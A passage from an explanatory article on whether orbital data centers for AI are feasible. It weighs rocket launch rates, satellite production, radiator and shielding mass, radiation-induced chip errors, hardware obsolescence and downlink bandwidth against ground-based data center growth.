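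Amazon's order of 120 launches is the largest launch contract in history. If Blue Origin used all of them for AI satellites, it could put about 4,550 tonnes in Google's orbit. At 30 watts per kilogram, those satellites would provide about 137 megawatts, roughly a seventh of Colossus 2's power. Even at 100 watts per kilogram, they would provide about 455 megawatts, less than half of Colossus 2's power.

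Counting the years to a gigawatt also hides a serious problem. If satellites last five years, a program that takes six or 19 years never gets there, because the earliest satellites stop working before the last ones arrive. The most computing a steady launch program can keep in orbit is

maximum power = launches per year × payload × specific power × lifetime

| Launch program, carrying only AI satellites | Maximum at 30 W/kg | Maximum at 100 W/kg |
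|---|---|---|
| Ten 7x2 launches a year, 28 tonnes each | 42 MW | 140 MW |
| 50 launches a year, 35 tonnes each | 260 MW | 880 MW |
| 104 launches of the 9x4 a year, 45 tonnes each | 700 MW | 2,300 MW |
| 180 Starship launches a year, 150 tonnes each | 4,100 MW | 13,500 MW |

The earlier middle case assumes New Glenn will launch ten times in 2028, while Blue Origin's target is two launches a week, or 104 a year. Even if Blue Origin met that target, flew only the larger version and turned away every other customer, it could not keep one Colossus 2 running in orbit at 30 watts per kilogram. New Glenn's capacity would therefore limit large-scale computing in orbit if companies had no other rocket.

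Starship could greatly raise that limit if SpaceX reaches the 180 flights a year in Google's paper. A fleet of about four gigawatts would be larger than any data center operating today, but small compared with the growth of computing on the ground. Turyshev cites projections that American data centers will add between 3.4 and 9.2 gigawatts of average demand a year from 2023 to 2028. At 30 watts per kilogram, adding the lower amount in orbit would take about 760 Starship flights a year, and the higher amount about 2,000.

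SpaceX's request for a million satellites implies similar numbers. If each satellite weighed only one tonne and lasted five years, maintaining the full network would take about 1,300 Starship flights a year, or three to four a day. Companies often seek FCC permission for more satellites than they ever build, so the request is better evidence of SpaceX's ambition than of its schedule.

Better satellites would help as much as more rockets. Doubling the specific power halves the number of launches needed, and doubling the satellites' lifetime halves the number of replacements. Google can work on both without waiting for Blue Origin or SpaceX, and the 2029 mission should provide its first measurements from rack-sized satellites.

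### Limits other than launch

Satellite production could limit AI computing in orbit before rocket capacity does. Amazon's top rate of 30 internet satellites a week comes to about 880 tonnes a year. A heavy-lift rocket carrying 35 tonnes on each of 50 flights a year could launch twice that. A gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kW each, which would take a factory more than six years to build at 30 a week. AI satellites would also be several times heavier than Amazon's and harder to build, since each needs large radiators and a rack's worth of chips.

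Cooling chips in orbit requires radiators, which add to the mass that rockets have to launch. Turyshev estimates that a spacecraft needs about 2,500 square meters of radiator, with a mass of 12.5 tonnes, to cool one megawatt of chips. The solar panels add 5,640 square meters and 16.9 tonnes. The radiators in his example run at 77 °C. Hotter surfaces give off much more heat, so radiators at 60 °C would need about 30% more area to cool the same chips. Chips that can run hotter would therefore reduce the number of launches, but heat also tends to make chips fail sooner.

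A satellite can launch on schedule and still fail to cool its chips evenly if coolant leaks, a pump stops, or a tiny meteoroid punctures a pipe. Cheaper rockets would let Google carry thicker radiators and spare pumps, but engineers would still have to make the cooling system work for years without repair.

Radiation shielding also adds mass. The 10 mm of aluminum in Google's radiation estimate has a mass of 27 kg per square meter. Thinning it to save mass would be risky. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rad behind 3.5 mm in a similar orbit, well above the level at which the memory in Google's chips began to show irregularities.

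Shielding won't stop every error. In Google's tests, a chip silently produced a wrong result about once for every 17 rad of radiation. At 150 rad a year, that is about nine errors per chip per year, or roughly one an hour in a cluster of 1,000 chips. During training, one error can spread into later calculations, so a large cluster would have to check its results regularly and sometimes restart from an earlier saved copy.

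Broken chips are also harder to deal with in orbit than on the ground, where a technician can replace one in minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips, which is simple but adds mass. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review of the field, also treats fault recovery as a basic design problem, alongside heat, power and intermittent connections.

Chips also go out of date. Turyshev calculates that if chips on the ground improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail each year, these losses almost double the cost of computing from a five-year satellite, relative to the newest chips. A slow launch queue would add to that cost, because chips stored for a year while Google waits for a rocket would lose close to a fifth of their value against newer ones before doing any work.

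How much data must travel between orbit and the ground depends heavily on the job. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. If a prompt and its answer together take about four kilobytes, a gigawatt of chips answering only such prompts would exchange less than 40 gigabits per second with the ground. NASA has already sent 200 gigabits per second from a satellite to the ground by laser, although clouds can block such a link. In one of Turyshev's examples, the work transfers 15 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt of it would need about 33,000 gigabits per second. Text answers therefore suit orbit much better than video or work that constantly reads large files on Earth.

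Turyshev expects the first useful orbital computing to process data that is already in space, such as satellite images, or to run inside communications networks. A satellite that sorts its images in orbit can send down only the useful ones, so the computer can be worth having even if it is expensive. Suncatcher's long-term aim is harder, because it would compete directly with ground-based data centers for customers on Earth.

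Demand for launches may depend on how quickly companies can get electricity on the ground. The main attraction of orbit is constant sunlight without a grid connection. In many places, even where the region produces plenty of electricity, power lines, transformers and permits take too long to get. Companies can also get around the grid by building gas turbines, solar panels or batteries beside their data centers. If those become quicker to install, far fewer customers will pay to put chips in orbit, and a shortage of heavy rockets would hardly matter to AI. If delays on the ground get worse, customers might accept a higher price to get computing capacity sooner, but at New Glenn's likely launch rate an orbital data center would not be faster to build.
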